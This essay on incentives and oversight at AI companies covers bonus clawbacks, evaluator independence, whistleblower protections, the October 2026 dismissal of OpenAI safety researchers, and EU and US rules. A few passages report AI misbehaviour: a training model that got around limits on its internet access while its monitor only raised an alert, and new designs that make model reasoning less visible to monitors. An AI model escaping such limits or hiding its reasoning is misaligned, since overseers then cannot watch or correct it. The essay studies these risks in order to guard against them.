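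Audits are especially hard to time at AI companies. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three launches between visits. More frequent audits would take more of the safety staff's time. The auditors also need specialists who understand the models, and giving more people access to the models and code makes a leak more likely. A company can hire an outside firm, which would be more independent but would need to take sensitive information outside, or it can appoint its own chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular jobs.

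Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to decide whom safety staff report to. They must assign responsibility for checking whether they manage severe risks adequately, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the checking.

Research on banks offers some indirect support for better controls. *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance* (Baugh, Ege and Yust) found that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls were later more likely to suffer large losses and less likely to make large gains. This suggests that strong controls do more than make banks timid, since timidity alone would be expected to reduce large gains too. But badly managed banks probably have both weak controls and poor results, so the finding doesn't prove that better controls would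 have helped them.

### Working with the team without working for it

NASA tried to separate technical judgment from launch pressure after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff depended on the programme for money. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

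NASA's technical authorities now include engineers and safety specialists who work alongside its programmes but are funded from outside them. We can't tell from the shuttle's later record whether this worked. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 missions, the chance of that was already about 67%.

An AI company could copy the separation of budgets and still leave its evaluators on the teams that build the agents. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed agents have a hidden fault. Embedded evaluators, who know the code, find eight of the faults, while evaluators in a separate division find five. If team leaders pass on only half of the embedded evaluators' findings, decision-makers hear about four faults from them and five from the separate division. Decision-makers hear about more faults from the embedded evaluators only if team leaders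 pass on more than five-eighths of the findings. If the evaluators stayed with the team but the head of safety set their pay and received their results directly, decision-makers might hear about all eight.

Embedded evaluators also persuade engineers to fix some faults before anyone writes a report. These fixes leave little record, so a company that counts only formal warnings will undervalue the people who prevent problems early. A head of safety who sets evaluators' pay without working alongside them may make this mistake, and should ask the engineers what the evaluators changed as well as counting formal warnings.

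Even if evaluators are paid separately, they can lose their independence over time. After two years with a team, they may share its optimism or hope to join it. The company could move them between teams, but they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful. It could also make them wait a year before joining a team whose launch they reviewed, which would make the career offers in Landier and colleagues' model less tempting.

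The head of safety still needs protection from the chief executive. A company can easily provide some of it by requiring the board to approve the head's pay and dismissal, and by having directors meet the head regularly without other executives present. This helps only if the directors can stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave. Within a week he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

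## Can pay make teams share the cost of failure?

Directors who can't judge a test result themselves can still approve a pay scheme. Suppose the company's board decides that if the invented security agent fails, the company will take back $5m of the bonuses it paid the team in earlier years. A failure would then cost the team $10m instead of $5m. At a 10% chance of failure, the team's expected cost rises from $0.5m to $1m, but it still expects to gain $1.8m from success:

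0.9 × $2m − 0.1 × $10m = $0.8m

The team would still launch. The highest chance of failure it would accept falls from 28.6% to 16.7%, which is above the company's limit of 6.25%.

Banks have used rules like this since the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, explains the terms. Under deferral, a bank pays part of a bonus later. Malus lets it cancel a deferred bonus before paying it, and clawback lets it recover a bonus it has already paid. A bonus cap limits how much an employee can earn from a risky bet. AI companies could use these tools and a few others, each of which changes a different part of the incentive problem.

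| Option | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Staff can't collect the whole reward before a slow failure appears | The size of the reward |
| Malus or clawback | A failure costs the team more | Losses larger than the pay the company can reach |
| Bonus cap | A success earns the team less | The team's small share of the loss |
| Safety bonus | Testing and safeguards earn money | Safety work that nobody measures |
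| Reward for finding faults | Bad news earns money | What executives do with the news |
| Cash instead of shares for evaluators | Evaluators don't lose share value when a launch stops | Pressure from managers |

### How much a company can take back

The team would be indifferent about launching the security agent only if a failure cost it $18m, so the company would have to claw back $13m in past bonuses. If each successful launch earns the team $2m, it would need seven past successes to have earned that much. Bringing the team's limit down to the company's would require a clawback of $25m, the bonuses from 13 successful launches. The rule restrains new teams least because they have no past bonuses to lose.

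Staff may also have spent the money or paid tax on it. Deferral avoids this because the company still holds the pay. At OpenAI, where stock pay averaged $1.5m per employee in 2025, a team of twenty would receive about $30m of stock in a year. The company could put the required $25m at stake by holding back a year's stock and cancelling most of it after a failure.

That would not work for a much larger loss. If a failure could cost the company $15bn, a 2% share would be $300m, or $15m per person. Once staff have lost everything the company can take, pay gives them no reason to prefer a $1.5bn accident to a $15bn one. For launches that could cause losses of this size, the company has to rely on reviewers who can refuse to approve them.

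Deferral also helps when people leave before a failure appears. In the earlier example, where a failure takes two years to appear, departures cut the team's expected cost of a failure to $2m and raised its limit to 50%. If the company held $5m of the team's pay for three years, including the pay of those who left, a failure would cost the team $7m and its limit would fall to 22%. A rival could undo this by compensating recruits for the deferred pay they lose.

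In a study of six large UK banks, Sakalauskaite and Harris found some evidence that pay deferral rules raised bankers' total pay, according to their summary on Bank Underground. They also found that the bonus cap didn't reduce total pay, because banks moved money from bonuses into salaries. If an AI company did the same, employees would gain less from a risky launch, but the company would also have less pay to cancel after a failure.

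### Loan officers in India

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) tested pay schemes on people who approve risky proposals for a living. The participants were 206 loan officers from commercial banks in India, who judged real applications for small business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid and could base the officers' pay on how the loans turned out.

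In each session an officer judged six files: four loans that had performed well, one that had gone bad, and one application the lender had refused. The officers didn't know this mix. Cole and colleagues compared three main schemes across 14,369 decisions.

| Scheme | What an officer earned | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one, 10 for declining | Officers approved 71% of applications |
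| Volume pay | A bonus for every approved loan, good or bad | Approvals rose by about 8 percentage points, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan |
| Rewards and penalties | A larger reward for good loans and a penalty for bad ones | Officers were 11 points less likely to approve bad loans, and profit per loan rose by $149 to $176 |

Under the baseline, an officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. The penalty made officers more selective but not much more cautious, as their overall approval rate fell by less than 4 percentage points. They also read more of each file. This is good evidence that sharing losses can improve decisions, at least when the losses are small enough to share.

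Volume pay also led officers to rate the same applications as safer, even though the ratings didn't affect their pay and the experimenters' staff never reviewed them. The difference was up to 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's main results and up to 0.3 in its introduction. The officers may have read less carefully, wanted to justify their approvals, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. Cole and colleagues point out that a bank that relies on these ratings could end up with worse loans that look safer on paper. An AI company that pays product teams for launches has reason to expect their risk reports to understate risk in the same way.

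Deferring rewards and penalties made officers less willing to buy information about loans. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each extra section of a file. With immediate rewards and penalties, they bought 1.2 more sections than officers on immediate baseline pay, but when the same payments came 90 days later, they bought about 0.45 fewer than that baseline. There were also signs that deferral made volume pay less harmful, because officers approved about as many loans but chose more profitable ones.

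The experiment tests only the downside of delaying pay. The economists knew how every loan had turned out before the session began, so they learned nothing new during the 90-day delay. A company that defers a launch bonus also gives hidden faults time to appear. Whether that benefit outweighs the weaker incentive to do careful work now probably depends on how slowly the company's failures emerge.

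Cole and colleagues imitated a clawback by giving loan officers 200 rupees at the start of a session that they could lose by making bad decisions. Officers screened slightly more carefully and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant, and their loans were not much more profitable. The sum was less than two hours' wages, so a clawback worth a year's pay might have a much larger effect.

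Reading effort varied more between individual loan officers than between pay schemes. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort read 45% more of each file than one at the 25th, while moving from the baseline scheme to rewards and penalties raised reading by 23%. Hiring careful people may therefore matter at least as much as how they are paid. AI launches also provide fewer outcomes on which to base pay. A loan officer sees many bad applications, and most defaults appear within five months, whereas a product team might make one dangerous launch a year and never see it fail.

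### A bank that paid for volume

*Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studied a bank that moved some of its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. It found that these officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. Together, the extra loans and the higher default rate imply about 62% more defaults.

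The approved loans looked no riskier in the bank's records. Officers had started giving more weight to hard information, such as figures on a form, and overlooked the impressions that had helped them spot bad borrowers. The bank's model for predicting defaults also stopped working, presumably because it had relied on officers to screen out risky applicants who looked fine on paper.

An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on a model's test scores. If bonuses for launches lead staff to ignore a colleague's sense that something is wrong, later models may have the same scores as earlier ones and still fail more often. The company's past record of safe launches would then be weaker evidence, because the people behind those launches had different incentives.

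*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to go bad, as one would expect if officers hurried to reach a monthly total. A launch bonus tied to a quarterly deadline could have the same effect, so an AI company might check whether products launched in the last week of each quarter have more faults.

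### Capped bonuses and high targets

Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) tested bonus rules in a laboratory experiment, described in the Bank of England working paper *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*. Participants took more risk when their bonuses rose with investment returns but losses carried no penalty. Both a bonus cap and malus reduced this risk-taking.

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019), the experimenters' summary on Bank Underground, reports that these effects weakened or disappeared when participants had to hit a high target to earn any bonus. Someone who plays safe and misses the target gets no bonus anyway, so the threat of losing it does little to discourage risk-taking. An AI team that receives a bonus only if its model beats a rival's is in a similar position. The summary also reports some evidence that a bonus cap discouraged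 people from searching for better projects, which would be a serious problem for a research company.

In a follow-up with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane made bonuses depend on how well people did compared with their peers. Participants took more risk, and the cap and malus again had much less effect. This fits the league-table experiments with finance professionals. If an AI company adds a clawback but still promotes only the managers with the most successful launches, the clawback may do little to reduce risk-taking.

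In a laboratory experiment, participants took less risk when they received a bonus only if their whole team avoided a loss. A company could similarly give product, safety and security staff a shared bonus that they all lose after a serious failure. Product managers would then have a reason to listen to security engineers, and colleagues who know each other's work could object early. However, everyone sharing the bonus would also have a reason to keep quiet about an accident. The participants were university students, as Jones reported for Reuters, and their careers were not at stake.

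### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security, after a US government review had called its security culture inadequate. It first did so in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, according to GeekWire (2025).

Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, gives the formula for Satya Nadella's cash bonus. His target bonus was $7.5m, three times his salary. Financial results determined 70% of the bonus, and the board's independent members scored him on a scale of 0% to 200% in three other categories. The table shows the dollar amounts calculated from the weights and scores.

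| Category | Weight | Score | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14m |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05m |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20m |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16m |
| Whole bonus | 100% | 127.4% | $9.56m |

A security score of zero would have cost Nadella $1.05m, about 1% of his total pay of more than $96m. Most of the rest came from performance stock awards, whose 2025 goals were all for revenue growth. The board uses the security bonus to show executives what it cares about, but the bonus could hardly outweigh the money they make from a successful product.

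The stock awards also favour risk in one respect. Microsoft adjusts them by comparing its three-year shareholder return with those of other S&P 500 companies. A result in the middle leaves the award unchanged, one in the bottom fifth cuts it by 25%, and one in the top fifth raises it by 50% if the return is also positive. An even chance of the top or bottom fifth would raise the average number of shares by 12.5%, or about $6m at the award's $50m target value. Part of that advantage disappears because the shares are worth less after a poor result.

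The board justified the security score mostly by citing effort. It credited Nadella with devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, and with progress in areas such as protecting identity systems and detecting threats. Hiding a breach would do little to raise such a score, since it doesn't depend directly on the number of breaches. But executives could raise it by spending heavily on security that didn't work.

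Nadella's pay fell to $90.6m in fiscal 2026 because of weaker Xbox revenue, according to *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026). His cash bonus was $10.3m, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which relays a Seattle Times report. The fall in his total pay was about four times the $1.5m pay difference between the best and worst possible security scores in 2025. We can't tell from these figures whether the bonus improved security, because Microsoft reorganised much of its security work at the same time.

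Microsoft can also claw back pay from senior leaders if it has to correct its accounts, or if a leader committed, knew of or was wilfully blind to a significant legal or compliance violation. A reckless launch that broke no law or company rule would meet neither condition. An AI company could extend such a policy to staff who withhold test results from reviewers. That would punish concealment without penalising honest decisions that turned out badly, but it would not restrain a team that disclosed everything and still wanted to take too much risk.

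### When safety pay encourages silence

Instead of taking back $13m after a failure, the company could promise the security agent's team a $13m bonus for every year without one. The effect on the launch decision is the same, because in both cases a failure costs the team $13m more. But the company then has to pay in every year without a failure. That must include years when the team launches nothing, because otherwise the bonus would become another reward for launching.

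Suppose the agent then causes an accident that only the team knows about, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will discover it. Reporting the accident costs the team its $13m bonus, while hiding it costs $3.9m on average, so the team gains by staying silent. A further penalty for concealment would have to exceed $30m to reverse this, and the team probably couldn't pay that much.

The company could let the team keep $10m of the bonus if it reports an accident promptly. Reporting would then cost the team $3m, less than the expected cost of silence, but the bonus would do less to discourage the risky launch. Independent records of what the agent does would ease this conflict by making hidden accidents easier to discover. If the chance of discovery rose to 90%, the company could take up to $11.7m from a team that reported an accident, and reporting would still cost less than hiding it.

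Staff can also improve a safety score without making the product safer. If a bonus depends on how many tests a model passes, the team has reason to propose easy tests. If it depends on the number of serious incidents, a manager may report a serious incident as minor. The loan officers in India inflated ratings that didn't even affect their pay. Like the contractor with a bonus for punctuality, the team may also neglect the parts of safety that the company can't measure.

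Rewards for finding faults give people a reason to look for them. The rewards can be generous, because even $1m is small compared with the $1.5bn a fault could cost the company. OpenAI paid far less, $6,500, to the researchers who found a way into its systems. But engineers might leave a fault for a friend to find, or report one fault as several. To prevent this, the company could exclude people who worked on the code from the rewards, have another team confirm each fault, and pay according to the damage it could have done.

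Paying evaluators no salary, only a very large prize if their warnings prove right, would take this idea too far. Capable people without savings couldn't afford the job, and those who took it might need money from someone with an interest in the result. They would also earn nothing for correctly judging a launch safe. The company could instead pay for accurate forecasts, but it can fully check a forecast only if the launch goes ahead.

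Large penalties can also make a team refuse good launches, even when the penalties match the company's incentives on average. If each of the twenty team members stood to gain $100,000 from a success and lose $1.5m from a failure, the team as a whole would take 2% of the company's gain or loss. With a 2% chance of failure, the company would expect to gain $68m and each member $68,000. Someone with a mortgage might still refuse to risk $1.5m, and so be more cautious than the company wants.

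### Cash for the people who judge the risk

Some critics of AI companies want them to pay risk evaluators only in cash. Evaluators who own shares can lose money by stopping a major launch. In the earlier example of a flagship model, the loss was $500,000. Paying only in cash removes that loss without requiring the company to measure safety.

Companies pay in shares partly to save cash, so a start-up might struggle to replace them with cash for all its staff. A large developer could afford to do so for just its evaluators. Replacing the average OpenAI stock award for 100 evaluators would cost $150m a year, a little over 1% of the company's 2025 revenue.

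Recruiting evaluators who are paid in cash instead of shares is a harder problem. Anthropic's shares more than tripled in value between the staff sale in April 2026 and the listing in November, and an evaluator paid in cash would have missed that gain. Skilled evaluators could move to research jobs that come with shares. The company could offer them more cash to compensate, but the people who accept might be those who already expect the company to do badly, which could bias their judgment in the other direction.

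The company would also have to define who counts as an evaluator. A researcher who moves into the role may already own millions of dollars of stock, and may want to move back a year later. If the rule covers only testers, the executives who act on their findings still hold shares, but extending it to everyone who influences a launch decision would cost much more.

The strongest argument for letting evaluators keep their shares is that executives may take a warning more seriously from someone who would lose money, say $500,000, if the launch were stopped. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator who holds shares as they do more than an outsider on a special contract. Supporters of paying evaluators in cash reply that a company should decide in advance how it will respond to each level of risk, so that its response doesn't depend on what the evaluator stands to lose. But few companies have rules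 that precise, and in practice executives judge a warning partly by who gives it.

But the $500,000 that makes a warning convincing also discourages evaluators from giving one. An evaluator who is 90% sure of a danger may still speak up, but one who is 20% sure may wait for more evidence. When a launch could cost $1,500m, the company needs to hear about a 20% risk, because that is more than three times the company's limit. Cash pay therefore suits a company that can investigate uncertain warnings, and matters less at one where executives ignore any warning short of proof.

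Another suggestion is to give staff shares that pay out only if the company's AI turns out to be both safe and enormously beneficial. Evaluators would then share in success without gaining from a reckless launch. But someone would have to judge whether the condition had been met. The payment might also be decades away, and the loan officers in India became less careful when their rewards were delayed by only 90 days.

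## What can objecting employees and outside authorities do?

An evaluator who warns executives that the hypothetical security agent is unsafe takes a personal risk, mostly for other people's benefit. Suppose the evaluator holds $5m of OpenAI shares, as in the earlier example, and a warning has a 20% chance of stopping the launch. The launch would lose the company $60m on average, so the warning is worth $12m to the company. The launch would reduce the value of the evaluator's shares by about $350 on average, so the warning is worth $70 to the evaluator. If giving the warning brings a 5% chance of dismissal, and a dismissed evaluator would forfeit $1.5m of unvested shares, the warning costs the evaluator $75,000 on average.

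Judging by money alone, the evaluator would speak up only if the chance of dismissal were below about 1 in 21,000, which no employer can credibly promise. Companies therefore depend on people who will accept a loss to stop a bad launch, but they can change how large that loss is. An evaluator willing to sacrifice $20,000 would speak up if the chance of dismissal were below 1.3%.

A warning can become less likely as more people know about a fault. Suppose one warning is enough to stop the launch, each witness would pay $40,000 to see it stopped, and speaking up costs a witness $20,000 on average. Each would rather someone else spoke up, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If two people know about the fault and each correctly judges how likely the other is to speak up, there is a 25% chance that neither does. With ten people, the chance that nobody speaks up rises to 46%, though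 halving the cost would cut it to 21%. Witnesses who talk to each other can avoid the problem by signing one warning together.

### Lowering the cost of an objection

An anonymous channel makes an objecting employee less likely to be fired, but it offers little protection when few people know the secret. If only five people saw a test result, an executive who reads an anonymous complaint about it has five suspects. The channel also has to carry messages both ways, because executives may need to ask the sender questions. OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024). The letter's signatories wanted companies to go further and not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

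A duty to answer warnings in writing makes an objection more likely to work. If this duty raised the chance of stopping the launch from 20% to 40%, the warning would be worth $24m to the company, and someone who cares about the result would have twice as much reason to speak. The dated exchange would also help an employee who later claimed retaliation by the company. However, a vindictive manager would know whom to blame for a signed objection.

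Legal protection reduces what an employee loses by being dismissed. If a court would restore two-thirds of the forfeited shares, the evaluator willing to sacrifice $20,000 would speak up if the chance of dismissal were at most 4%, instead of 1.3%. But a case can take years, and a former employee may need the money sooner. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work can also misuse the protection by raising a safety concern first and then calling the dismissal retaliation.

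Some contracts discourage employees from speaking publicly even after they have left and have no job to lose. From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Those shares were often most of what they had earned. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told a journalist, and Sam Altman then dropped the threat to take back shares. In July 2024 whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

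### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal report, describes the months before the dismissals.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper in favour of preserving this ability, with Wang as a co-author. In summer 2026 some staff at AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed it with a director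 and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

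On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

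OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the firings. OpenAI's position comes mainly from a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers gave theirs in interviews, an open letter and posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

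| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and the inquiry found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | Korbak believes it was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models; Balesni believes they put safety before the company's near-term interests |
| Secrets | They mishandled sensitive information | None of them gave confidential information to anyone outside |
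| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice |
| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself a problem | OpenAI told Wang she had opened it repeatedly; she says she opened a message by mistake and reported it, after asking OpenAI months earlier to remove her access |
| Explanation | Individual employment matters stay private | OpenAI put nothing in writing |

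Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni has not ruled out an innocent explanation, writing that part of him hoped it was a badly run investigation made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep.

OpenAI's public silence is weak evidence either way. A company with good reasons might keep them private to protect its former employees or prepare for a lawsuit, and a company with bad reasons would have nothing to gain by publishing them. Legal caution might also explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the three researchers a written explanation of their own conduct, but protecting their privacy wouldn't. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who had used Signal with outsiders in the same way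 but had raised no safety concerns. The researchers' account would become more likely if OpenAI had kept those staff, and OpenAI's account would become more likely if it had dismissed them too.

Past cases affect how people read the 2026 dismissals. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. Aschenbrenner claims the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board, which thezvi finds credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. According to the same article, most outsiders who discussed the 2026 dismissals sided with the researchers. Many of those outsiders already distrusted OpenAI, so their agreement adds little evidence about what happened.

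The dismissals can discourage warnings even if OpenAI is right about the reasons. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI punished dissent. If it did, the colleague expects a 10% chance of dismissal for raising a concern, and if it didn't, 1%:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

The evaluator willing to sacrifice $20,000 would have spoken at 1% but would stay silent at 3.7%. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but colleagues who can't tell which conduct OpenAI punished have reason to avoid anything similar.

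A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, especially if the secrets would help competitors build a more dangerous model. It can do this without frightening everyone else if staff know in advance what they may share and with whom. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also claimed that they had talked to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. A written list of permitted contacts and topics would have made that claim easy to check. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, according to thezvi.

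In a letter of 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight exists, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including whether it has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

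A letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to hand over records. After Rep. Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, he called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because it left out the logs they had requested, according to his office. In the October letter, the lawmakers complained that the reply also didn't mention the employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring. They had learned of those warnings from the New York Times, so they could ask about them only because someone inside OpenAI had already taken the risk of speaking.

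Better monitoring could make companies less dependent on brave employees. On the day of the October letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A replay is easier than a live test if the monitors' developers already knew what the attack looked like. Unless the alarm stops the model automatically, a person still has to act on it, under the same deadlines as before.

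### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and explained his decision in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

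Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He argued that a method based on trial and error will produce errors, which become more serious as models become more capable. One of his examples was a model in training that got around limits on its internet access. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, the monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. Robinson contrasted this with nuclear power stations, which have several layers of protection so that one failed part or mistaken operator doesn't cause a disaster.

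According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that its pace made this next to impossible. He therefore left to press for change from outside. "I believe that we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws," he wrote, as quoted by Business Today. He proposed that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that scientists learn how to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

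Robinson's diagnosis fits the overconfident team better than the self-interested one. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he described a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". If he is right, outside experts who correct the team's estimate of the risk would help more than larger penalties. If the optimism comes partly from what staff stand to gain, the company needs both the experts and the penalties.

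OpenAI replied that it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with external evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so Robinson's criticism doesn't apply to every decision. He saw closely how OpenAI prepared launches in his former job, but his essay is one person's judgment of a company with thousands of employees.

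Resignation is a credible warning because the employee gives up a job and perhaps shares. But each employee can use it only once, and it removes a cautious person from the next decision.

### What the EU code asks of a company's incentives

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is unusual in addressing staff incentives directly. Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter commits companies to "promote a healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for managing severe risks treat them in a balanced way. One example it gives of such a culture is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" who assess and reduce these risks, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Another is letting people challenge decisions about risk.

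For the security agent, the example about incentives would count against giving an evaluator a bonus that depends on the agent launching on time. The example about independence would count against letting the product team's leader set the evaluator's pay. The measure covers a product manager with a launch bonus only if the company has given that person some responsibility for managing the risk. A company could therefore protect its evaluators without changing the launch team's incentives.

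The measure also lists anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, internal channels that people actually use, and a whistleblower policy that the company explains to its workers every year. Another example is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about severe risks. METR and Redwood Research are not authorities, so that example would not clearly cover someone in Korbak's or Balesni's position.

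Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all of it, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. The EU's AI Act applies to all of them if they offer models in the EU. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while the others have to show it by other means.

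The European Commission enforces the Act, not the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. But the Act contains no provision on launch bonuses, and Measure 8.3 gives only examples, so the Commission would struggle to fine a company for its bonus scheme alone. It could more easily treat the scheme as one reason to doubt the company's risk assessment.

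The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same date. An employee who reports a breach through the official channels is therefore legally protected whether or not the employer signed the code.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of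 damage.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Employees can therefore stay anonymous and still get a written answer, and their warnings bypass managers who might not pass them on. But a quarterly report would arrive too late to stop a launch planned for next week.

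SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that the protected warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A vague claim that the employee breached trust would probably not meet that standard.

If the three researchers brought a case under SB 53, the result might depend on which conversations they lost their jobs over. Their warnings to superiors at OpenAI could be protected if they reasonably believed that hidden reasoning created a catastrophic danger. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt would be harder to protect, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. A product engineer who noticed the same danger may not be covered, because the law protects only people whose job includes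 managing such risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees must rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee comparing Illinois's SB 315 with these laws would need to check whether it covers people outside the safety team, who they may report to, and who must prove the reason for a dismissal.

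A legal duty to report incidents strengthens an objecting employee's position. If the company must tell the state about a serious accident within days, executives who hide it risk breaking the law, and an engineer who wants to report it can cite the duty instead of only a personal opinion. The duty doesn't help much before a first accident, when an employee has only a worry to report.

### Promises without penalties

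On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House, promising to "self-police" AI development, as Tom's Hardware describes it. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Donald Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court.
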